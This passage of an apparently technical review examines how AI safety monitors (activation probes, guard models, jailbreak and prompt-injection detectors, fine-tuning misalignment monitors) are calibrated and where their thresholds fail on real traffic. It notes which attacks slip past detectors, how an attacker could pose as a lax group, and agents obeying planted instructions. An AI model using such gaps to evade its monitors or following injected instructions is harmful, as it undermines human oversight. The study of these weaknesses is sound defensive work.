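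Some of these failures come from the threshold. The threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, ranged from 0.01 on Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. On Deepset, F1 was 8 points lower at a threshold of 0.5 than at the best threshold. The best threshold was also 0.01 on BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, but this is not very informative because 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious and flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98. AUROC on BIPIA was only 0.655, which means malicious prompts often scored below benign ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

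Another possible cause is disagreement about labels. The dataset creators defined attacks differently, so a probe that had learned 16 definitions perfectly could still misclassify prompts under the seventeenth. Fomin does not separate errors caused by differing definitions from failures to recognise attacks.

### Dataset-specific cues

To find out which cues the probes use, Fomin trained versions on the output of sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i was missing:

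retention rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

A retention near 1 means the feature stays important whichever dataset is missing. Fomin classed a feature as a dataset shortcut when its retention was below 0.5. This applied to 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama share depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects them will lose weight when that dataset is removed.

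Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier hardly changed its performance on the omitted datasets, and Fomin does not claim that the features cause the gap. He then removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Directions that identify a dataset evidently also help identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete them.

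None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the datasets and training against a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. The probes have access to dataset cues and rely on something that does not transfer, but Fomin's experiments do not show which cues are responsible.

### Existing guard models

Fomin also ran several existing monitors on the benchmark. The next table compares three of them (the first three rows) with the Llama probe, whose threshold he adjusted to match each monitor's FPR on the harmless datasets.

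| Monitor | FPR | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password extraction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
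| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Each monitor does well on some kinds of attack and badly on others. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognise harmful conversations, caught nearly all harmful requests but few injections. Fomin writes in his introduction that the probe outperforms all three on indirect injections at a matched FPR, but in the table, at an FPR of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%.

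The perfect score on password extraction is hard to interpret. Every prompt in that dataset contains the same system message about a secret password, and the dataset has no harmless conversations with that message. PromptGuard 2 may have flagged the prompts because of the message rather than the attack.

In a smaller test, the prompted Llama model detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four wordings was used for its instruction. With the wording that gave the highest rate, which told it to act as a security analyst, the model also flagged 91% of harmless emails from BIPIA. Changing an instruction can therefore move a monitor's operating point as much as changing a threshold.

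### What the omitted datasets have in common with the rest

Leaving out a dataset does not make the test independent if a similar one remains in training. Fomin measured this by leaving out whole categories of datasets. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71% when either AdvBench or HarmBench was left out of training, but 45% when both were. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy changed by at most one point. The false positive rate rose from 5.8% to 9.5% when all five harmless datasets were left out instead of one.

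In these comparisons, adding a second set of harmful requests helped considerably with the first, and adding several harmless datasets reduced false alarms on a new one. However, Fomin audited the benchmark and found that 10.5% of it had exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset does not remove its copies from the others, so some of the low FPRs above may be too optimistic.

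Datasets can also share a generator, a template or a research group's idea of an attack without sharing any text. Fomin acknowledges that the test understates the deployment gap when the datasets share methods, and that it can err in either direction when they don't resemble production traffic. The test also doesn't measure what happens when attackers adapt. Its result is best treated as an estimate for another public dataset of a similar kind. The FPR on real user traffic has to be measured separately.

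### Misleading validation scores elsewhere

A random split can overstate performance even within a single collection. *Beyond Linear Probes* validated its probes on a random 20% of WildGuardMix's training data and tested them on the dataset's official test set. The linear probe on Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 97.8 in validation and 88.0 on the test set. On the other three models, its F1 fell by 10 to 12 points. Some of the drop may be due to a different share of harmful prompts in the test set, which affects F1.

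The benefit of more complex probes was also smaller on the test set than in validation. On Qwen3-30B, a small neural network scored 1.8 points above the linear probe in validation, but the two were practically equal on the test set.

A larger drop occurred at PAN 2026, a set of shared tasks in which teams submit systems for text analysis. One task was to decide whether a model's written reasoning was safe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports that the macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of a fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test set. The training texts were in one language and averaged 40 to 56 steps. The test texts covered more than 15 languages and averaged five steps.

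Of the four supervised or rule-based approaches Condrey lists, the two with the highest validation scores also had the highest test scores. His results therefore do not support his claim that validation and test scores were inversely related. Validation scores gave some indication of which systems were better, but greatly overstated how well they would work.

The team's final result, a score of 0.66 and third place out of seven, came from a system other than XLM-RoBERTa. That system used language models to judge whether the user's question was harmful, searched for refusals in 22 languages, and combined both results with other language-model verdicts.

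In the related task of telling human from AI solutions, one dataset cue was a "Final Answer" marker that appeared in 93.6% of the AI-written training solutions but in none of the test data. A developer can look for such cues without labels by counting how often each feature occurs in new data. This is only a first check, because a feature can occur in new data and still add little there. Condrey added vocabulary measures that apply to any text, and they raised validation F1 by 0.172 but test F1 by only 0.009.

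### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Most of the datasets so far contrast attacks with unrelated material, such as office emails, so a probe can do well by recognising dangerous subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can also distinguish what a user wants to do, using 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one person might want to deploy malware and the other to analyse it after an attack.

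Schwarz, an independent researcher, trained probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. He set each threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests would trigger an alarm. On unused AdvBench requests and XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts chosen to be hard for monitors, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on all five models. On the main set of 70 pairs, it ranged from 0.701 to 0.860.

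At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, they had flagged at most 1.2% of harmless prompts, so a developer who used only XSTest to check for false alarms on difficult prompts would have missed the problem.

The probes still detected some of the difference within a pair. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 of 70 pairs. However, scores also varied between topics, so a harmless request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another. Choosing new thresholds on some pairs and testing them on others still gave an average error of 23–33% across the two classes, so the ranking had worsened as well as the threshold.

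Other classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Two classifiers that used only words or strings of characters scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data, but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. A classifier can therefore score high on the broad data by doing little more than recognising vocabulary.

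Better training data helped, but it did not settle whether the probes use context. On three models, classifiers trained on the matched pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.980 on pairs left out of training, which means the activations contain useful information. But a word-based classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so the language models that wrote the pairs left clues in the wording.

Schwarz also fitted two more complex kinds of probe to 3,008 requests from 43 categories. With thresholds that flagged only one of 479 harmless validation requests, these probes flagged 13–26% of the harmless requests in the main pairs and 87–97% of the harmful ones. This was a large improvement over the first probes, but Schwarz had changed both the data and how the probes read the activations.

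Schwarz labelled the pairs without a second human reviewer, and an automated judge agreed that the requests in a pair had a similar form only 72% of the time. The false-positive rates apply to deliberately difficult requests, not to ordinary traffic.

### A fine-tuning monitor tested on new datasets

Leaving datasets out can also be part of developing a monitor. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for training runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Testing many answers after every few training steps is expensive, so the monitor estimates the problem from activations:

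1. Before training, find seven directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking.
2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved along each direction.
3. Use these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers.
4. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The monitor's training data came from four models fine-tuned on four datasets, three times each with different random seeds. Nghiem and colleagues chose the 6% threshold partly by leaving out one seed at a time. This checks whether a threshold holds up despite random variation between runs, but not whether it works on new data, so they tested the monitor on three datasets they had not used to calibrate it.

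Using a random forest, one of three prediction methods, the monitor missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A second method missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor used the same 6% threshold to raise an alarm.

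The new datasets also partly resembled the calibration data. All the dangerous runs came from datasets of risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues later removed all three advice datasets from a larger calibration set, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, the only remaining one that had produced dangerous runs on every model, the monitor missed 68%. The monitor could therefore detect most dangerous checkpoints on an unfamiliar subject if calibration included enough dangerous runs of another kind.

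Nghiem and colleagues also used the extreme-sports data for a matched test, fine-tuning models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions. With extreme sports excluded from calibration, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. Harmless training could also change activations substantially, so the size of the change alone would not have been a reliable sign of danger.

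Some changes affected the threshold much more than the ranking. When Nghiem and colleagues reworded the prompts that define the seven directions and refitted the monitor, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. A new threshold reduced it to 4.6%. When they calibrated the monitor on runs that updated only a small set of added weights and then applied it to full fine-tuning, AUROC was 0.92–0.93, but the miss rate rose to about 22%.

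## Thresholds set on curated prompts and applied to real user traffic

When Nghiem and colleagues changed how they set up their fine-tuning monitor, its ranking stayed more reliable than its threshold. Jailbreak detectors can have the same weakness on prompts from real chatbot users. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts, but on real users' harmless prompts one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks.

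Calibration transfer means that a threshold set on one distribution keeps its intended error rate on another. It can fail even if a detector ranks attacks well on both.

### Five detectors on curated and real prompts

Four of the five detectors use the internals of the monitored model. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts called anchors, half harmless and half malicious. A linear probe is trained on the same 1,600 prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks for activations related to refusal. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the text is, one stretch at a time.

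The researchers ran the detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on twelve families of published jailbreaks. Some append a string of characters to a request, while others translate it, split it into parts or rephrase it persuasively.

They chose each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated collection of general instructions that Fomin also used. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that people sent to chatbots. The table gives the results for ToxicChat.

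| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the false positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

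### Why the false alarms increased

A threshold based on 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so luck affects it. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tests a detector for watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output, over 20 random splits into 200 and 800 cases. The actual FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6% against a nominal 5%, even though random splits create no systematic shift. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would keep the FPR below about 9% in 95% of cases, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher.

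Sample size could also have distorted the comparison between curated and real calibration data, because the researchers had about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts but only 200 from Dolly. To check this, they recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets of 200 prompts. MTK still raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the advantage came from the kind of prompt rather than the number. The researchers describe this check only for MTK.

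Some of the apparent false alarms might have been correct, since WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, although this filter would miss subtler attacks. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is that Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless anchors. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the anchors and therefore scored unusually low. This made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. A developer can reduce this problem by calibrating on a source absent from the training data, as Kramár and colleagues did. The shared source is only part of the explanation, because windowed perplexity has no anchors and still flagged 12–17%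 of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

### The price of recalibration

Raising the threshold to suit real prompts reduces detection as well as false alarms. The next table shows the linear probe's mean detection rate over the twelve attack families.

| Model | Dolly threshold, 5% budget | ToxicChat threshold, 5% budget | ToxicChat threshold, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
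| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The probe did not get worse at recognising attacks between the first column and the second. Its 95.4% detection rate on Llama-2 came with a 19.8% FPR on ToxicChat, so a developer who expected 95.4% detection at a 5% FPR would have combined two figures that never occurred together on real prompts.

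At a 1% budget, the linear probe averaged 41.6% on Llama-3, the best mean of any detector that uses the model's internals. MTK averaged only 17.4% on the same model, despite a mean AUROC of 0.962. These means weight every family equally, although the smallest has 19 prompts and most have 500.

Detection rates also differed widely between prompt families, which the means don't show. With the ToxicChat threshold at 5%, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of a set of user-shared jailbreaks but 3.4% of translated requests, even though its AUROC on the translated requests was 0.902. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

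Such gaps occur when a family's scores lie close together just below the threshold. On Llama-2, moving MTK's threshold so that the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection of suffix attacks, which append a string of characters, from 11.4% to 100%. An operator might accept 22,000 more false alarms per million harmless prompts for that. But because detection changes so sharply with the threshold, a slightly different calibration sample could produce either result, so the detection rate at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate after the next recalibration.

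The published suffix attacks all contain the same underlying request, so the result might have been specific to that request. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 suffix attacks with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught more than 93% of the same requests on both Llama models but only 6.7% on Vicuna.

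Windowed perplexity had the opposite strengths. At a 1% false-positive budget, it caught every published suffix attack on three of the four models, but its mean detection rate over all attack families was at most 17.1%. Running it alongside an internal detector would catch some of the attacks that one of them misses. If each has its own 1% budget, the two together can flag up to 2% of harmless prompts.

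Missing a jailbreak prompt does not always lead to harm, because the model may still refuse or give a useless answer. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and they used their own adaptations of HiddenDetect and, on models other than Llama-2, of GradSafe.

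### Changing the reference data

If a detector misses one kind of attack, the obvious remedy is to include examples of it in the reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, whose anchors affect every score directly. At each layer, MTK orders the anchors by their distance from the prompt and computes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k,

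where mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest harmless anchor. Suppose k = 3 and the four nearest anchors are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless and harmless. The harmless ones have ranks 1, 3 and 4, so r is 2.67. An algorithm called an Isolation Forest then gives a high score to prompts whose sequence of ranks across the layers looks unusual compared with that of harmless prompts.

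MTK therefore detects unusual prompts, which are not necessarily malicious. On three of the four models, suffix attacks had fewer malicious anchors nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did.

The researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious anchors with prompts that resemble suffix attacks, without reusing any test prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 anchors with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. After each change, they refitted the Isolation Forest and set a new threshold for a 5% FPR. Each cell below gives the detection rate for suffix attacks, followed by the mean for the other eleven families, averaged over three sets of anchors.

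| Change to the anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Suffix-attack replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

New anchors from broader reference data raised detection of suffix attacks on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. Detection of the other families fell by about 6 percentage points, a loss most developers would accept. On Mistral, the new anchors made detection worse for suffix attacks and much worse for everything else. With shuffled and random variants of the new anchors, detection of the other families was 12.0% and 13.8%, respectively.

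On Llama-2, the other families lost 4.6 points with the suffix-attack anchors and 5.5 points in the control, with ordinary replacements, so that loss is probably unrelated to suffix attacks. On Mistral, ordinary replacements account for only 5.5 points of the almost 38-point loss.

However, the experiment kept the total at 1,600 anchors, so the detector lost 200 examples of ordinary malicious requests whenever it gained 200 suffix attacks. Adding the new anchors to the full original set might do less damage, but it would still change the ranks for every prompt, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold.

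Even the random draw of anchors had a large effect. When the researchers drew new anchors from the same sources and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of suffix attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Of 50 runs, the published configuration had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but a developer who builds such a detector with a new random draw should expect a lower score.

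Errors in the reference data can also inflate a detector's measured performance. Three badly formatted examples in the malicious pool happened to lie close to suffix attacks on Llama-2. Across 50 draws, AUROC for suffix attacks rose with the number of these examples among the anchors, and replacing them with clean ones lowered it.

### New tasks and topics

A threshold can also raise false alarms on unfamiliar harmless traffic that doesn't come from real users. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes a monitor that guards email agents against instructions hidden in old messages. It measures how much text an agent's reply shares with the messages the agent retrieved, since a copied instruction could spread to the next agent. The threshold raised no false alarms in calibration but flagged many harmless replies once the request templates and source formats changed.

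The stricter, calibrated threshold eliminated most of the monitor's detections without controlling false alarms. Of 19 replies that caused two later agents to follow a planted instruction, the monitor caught 11 at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold. Its AUROC for separating these 19 replies from the harmless ones was 0.644, so no other threshold would have worked well either.

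Most of the false alarms came from tasks that involve copying. With the default threshold and the second model, the monitor flagged all 96 replies for which the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template, but only two of the 96 acknowledgments and paraphrases. The overall FPR was 51% because half the tasks in the test set involve copying. If copying made up 10% of an office's requests, the same monitor would flag about 12% of harmless replies.

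A change of topic can have a similar effect. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested an activation-based compliance detector on 20 domains, setting a threshold for a 5% FPR in each and applying it to the other 19. The median FPR was 7%, which many operators could tolerate, but in the worst 5% of cases it was at least 26–31%. Ranking transferred much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs of domains. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, so a developer who looked only at mean accuracy would hardly have noticed a problem.

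Thresholds can also become too strict. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) describe a probe to find where a language model is reciting its training data. They chose a threshold that 10% of positions in the Pile, a large text collection, would exceed. The share above the threshold was 10.1% on other Pile text, 12.7% on chatbot instructions and 3.8% on answers full of numbers. These are alarm rates, not false positive rates, because nobody labelled which positions were recitations.

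### Probability calibration of guard models

If a monitor's score were the true probability of harm, a threshold of 0.9 would have the same meaning for every kind of traffic. Making scores match true probabilities is the other sense of calibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how well nine guard models did this on 12 benchmarks. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's confidence with its accuracy:

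ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here N is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model averages 95% confidence in one bin but is right only 80% of the time, that bin adds 15 percentage points multiplied by its share of the predictions.

WildGuard had the lowest mean expected calibration error (ECE) for judging prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging replies, at 11.4%. The researchers plotted four models' confidence on WildGuard's own test prompts, and three of them made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the replies. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on Llama 2's replies to jailbreaks and 49.4% on Solar's.

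A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers usually fit T on labelled data from the traffic they expect, but Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest alone and applied it to the other benchmarks. This reduced the ECE of Aegis-Guard-Permissive, another guard model, from 18.6% to 11.4% on XSTest, but increased it from 8.2% to 14.9% on the real user prompts in ToxicChat. A correction fitted on one curated dataset can therefore fail to transfer, just as an alarm threshold can.

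Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It runs the guard model on an empty input to measure the model's bias towards one answer, then corrects for that bias. This lowered mean ECE on prompts for five of six guard models, though often by less than a percentage point. On replies, it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Later studies report similar problems. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were overconfident, and that training for semantic robustness reduced the error about as much as temperature scaling did. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but give unreliable confidence estimates. The paper's own model had the lowest mean expected calibration error, 8.75%.

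Temperature scaling can improve a monitor's probabilities, but it keeps all cases in the same order. *Safety-Flag* (2026) points out that it also leaves false alarms and misses unchanged. That is true when the monitor picks the more likely label, or when the developer sets a new threshold for the same FPR. But with a fixed probability threshold of 0.9, an alarm requires a raw score difference of 2.2 when T = 1 and 6.6 when T = 3, so raising T without changing the threshold leads to fewer alarms.

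Even correct probabilities would not keep the FPR constant across different kinds of traffic, because the FPR depends on how many harmless prompts look suspicious. For a fixed alarm budget, converting scores into FPRs is more direct. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) does this using only harmless samples. An operator can then use one converted score to block at 0.1%, send an alert at 1% and escalate at 10%. The method assumes that harmless traffic stays comparatively stable while attacks change quickly. If the harmless samples don't represent the traffic, the thresholds can miss their target FPRs, as the move from Dolly to ToxicChat shows.

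### Pooled, per-group and worst-group thresholds

A developer with several harmless datasets has to decide how to combine them. Suppose that C₁ … C_G are calibration sets for G groups of harmless traffic, such as products, languages or tasks. With the quantile rule from the start, there are three ways to set a threshold:

- A pooled threshold comes from all the groups together: τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C₁ ∪ … ∪ C_G }.
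- Per-group thresholds apply the rule to each group separately: τ_g = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C_g }.
- The worst-group threshold is the highest of these, applied to all traffic: τ = max(τ₁, …, τ_G).

The worked example shows how they differ. In it, three groups of harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with means of 0, 0.5 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful prompts have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation, and the budget is 1%.

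| Method | Threshold | FPR, mean 0 | FPR, mean 0.5 | FPR, mean 1 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 75% |
| Pooled, equal shares | 3.00 | 0.13% | 0.61% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Per-group | 2.33, 2.83, 3.33 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75%, 57%, 37% |
| Worst-group | 3.33 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 1.0% | 37% |

The pooled threshold meets the 1% budget on average, but the third group's FPR is more than twice that. The threshold also depends on the mix of calibration data. If 90% of the calibration prompts come from the first group and 5% from each of the others, the pooled threshold is 2.50 and the third group's FPR is 6.6%. Adding a small sample of real traffic to a large curated set would therefore do little to control the FPR on real traffic. When the groups stay the same and only their shares change, reweighting the calibration cases can correct the mix.

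A threshold chosen on pooled data can be far from the best threshold for an individual dataset. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin found that the best threshold for all datasets together was 0.01, while the best for one of them was 0.73. The pooled threshold raised overall F1 to 0.848, from 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5.

The worst-group threshold keeps every known group within budget, but here it cuts detection from 75% to 37%. A single difficult group determines the threshold for everyone, even if it contributes little traffic. The threshold also doesn't protect against groups missing from the calibration data. A fourth group with a mean of 1.5 would have an FPR of 3.4%.

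Per-group thresholds avoid most of that loss. If attacks are spread evenly over the three groups, mean detection is 56%, compared with 50% for the pooled threshold at the same overall FPR. Per-group thresholds work better still when a group's harmful prompts score higher along with its harmless ones, because the group's threshold then rises with both. For example, if harmful prompts in the third group had a mean score of 4, the threshold of 3.33 would catch 75% of them.

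The monitor must know which group a prompt belongs to, though, and attackers may be able to choose their group. An attacker who can make a request look like part of the third group is detected 37% of the time. Groups the operator controls, such as the product or customer account, are safer than groups a classifier infers from the text. For the email agents, the operator could tell quotation tasks from ordinary replies by using the user's original request, which is trusted.

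*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures the downside of the cautious approach for detectors of machine faults and AI-generated images. These systems accept an input or set it aside, and an error budget limits the share of errors among accepted inputs. In a simulation with six groups, Zhou and Wang calibrated thresholds on three groups, using a rule with a statistical guarantee, and tested them on the other three. With the pooled threshold, the error rate exceeded a 10% budget in 27% of trials. With the most cautious per-group threshold, it exceeded the budget in 1% of trials, but the share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%. Part of that drop occurred because each group alone had few calibration cases, which made the rule more cautious.

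Their image experiment shows how a pooled threshold can hide a group with a high error rate. Among the accepted images, the error rate was 0–2% for two of the seven image generators and 23–30% for two others. Whether a test exceeded its 20% error budget depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from calibration. No test exceeded the budget when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and every test did when it included all three.

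## Alarm budgets for AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of actions to finish a task, so a monitor that scores each action has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm, whereas a chatbot monitor may score only one prompt. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud set thresholds for whole tasks and tested whether monitors that rank cases well could also work within alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. None of the monitors met the study's full standard for a usable alarm, which included detecting at least 80% of target cases at both budgets.

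| Data | What the monitor predicts | Unit | Harmless units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Whether a message is high-stakes | One message | 69 |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instruction | One attack case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

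"Harmless" here means the event the monitor should predict does not occur. The high-stakes data come from McKenzie and colleagues. AgentDojo is a test environment in which agents use tools such as email while an attacker plants instructions in the tools' results. ST-WebAgentBench contains browser tasks with rules the agent must follow.

### Counting false alarms per task

Suppose that each of n harmless actions in a task has a probability p of setting off an alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

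1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each harmless action has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for a task with five actions, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. A developer who measures the false positive rate over individual actions would report 5%, but reviewers would have to look at 40% of harmless ten-action tasks. To keep the rate for those tasks at 5%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.5%.

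Actions within a task share a goal and a context, so their alarms are probably not independent. The rate per action therefore doesn't determine the rate per task. If each of ten actions has a 5% alarm rate, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten always triggered together, to 50%, if no two ever did. Gao avoids this problem by giving each unit a single score, the highest among its harmless actions or attempts, and setting the threshold on those scores.

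Long runs can also distort AUROC. Failed runs often last longer, so a monitor can rank them highly just because their scores have had more time to rise. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, tested one that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. The monitor's AUROC was 0.979, but it fell to 0.637 after correction for exposure time.

A monitor can also combine evidence from several steps instead of reacting to the highest score. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. Their monitor keeps a running total,

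Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5),

where Sₜ combines six signs of trouble at step t, such as unusual changes on the screen. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold set on complete successful runs. With a 10% budget, it flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. The calibration and test tasks came from the same benchmark, and Kumar and colleagues say that the monitor needs recalibration under distribution shift.

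### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

The quantile rule sets the threshold for an FPR equal to the budget, so random variation often pushes the true rate above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold to give an FPR of at most 5% on the sample. The true FPR exceeded 5% about half the time.

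Gao instead requires 95% confidence that the true FPR is within budget. Conformal risk control, by contrast, bounds an average error. The number of calibration units needed follows from a short argument:

1. Let c be the score that a share α of all harmless units exceed. A threshold below c breaks the budget.
2. The safest threshold that the calibration data can supply is their highest score.
3. That score is below c only if all m calibration scores are, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ if the units are independent.
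4. This probability must be at most δ, the accepted risk of breaking the budget, so (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

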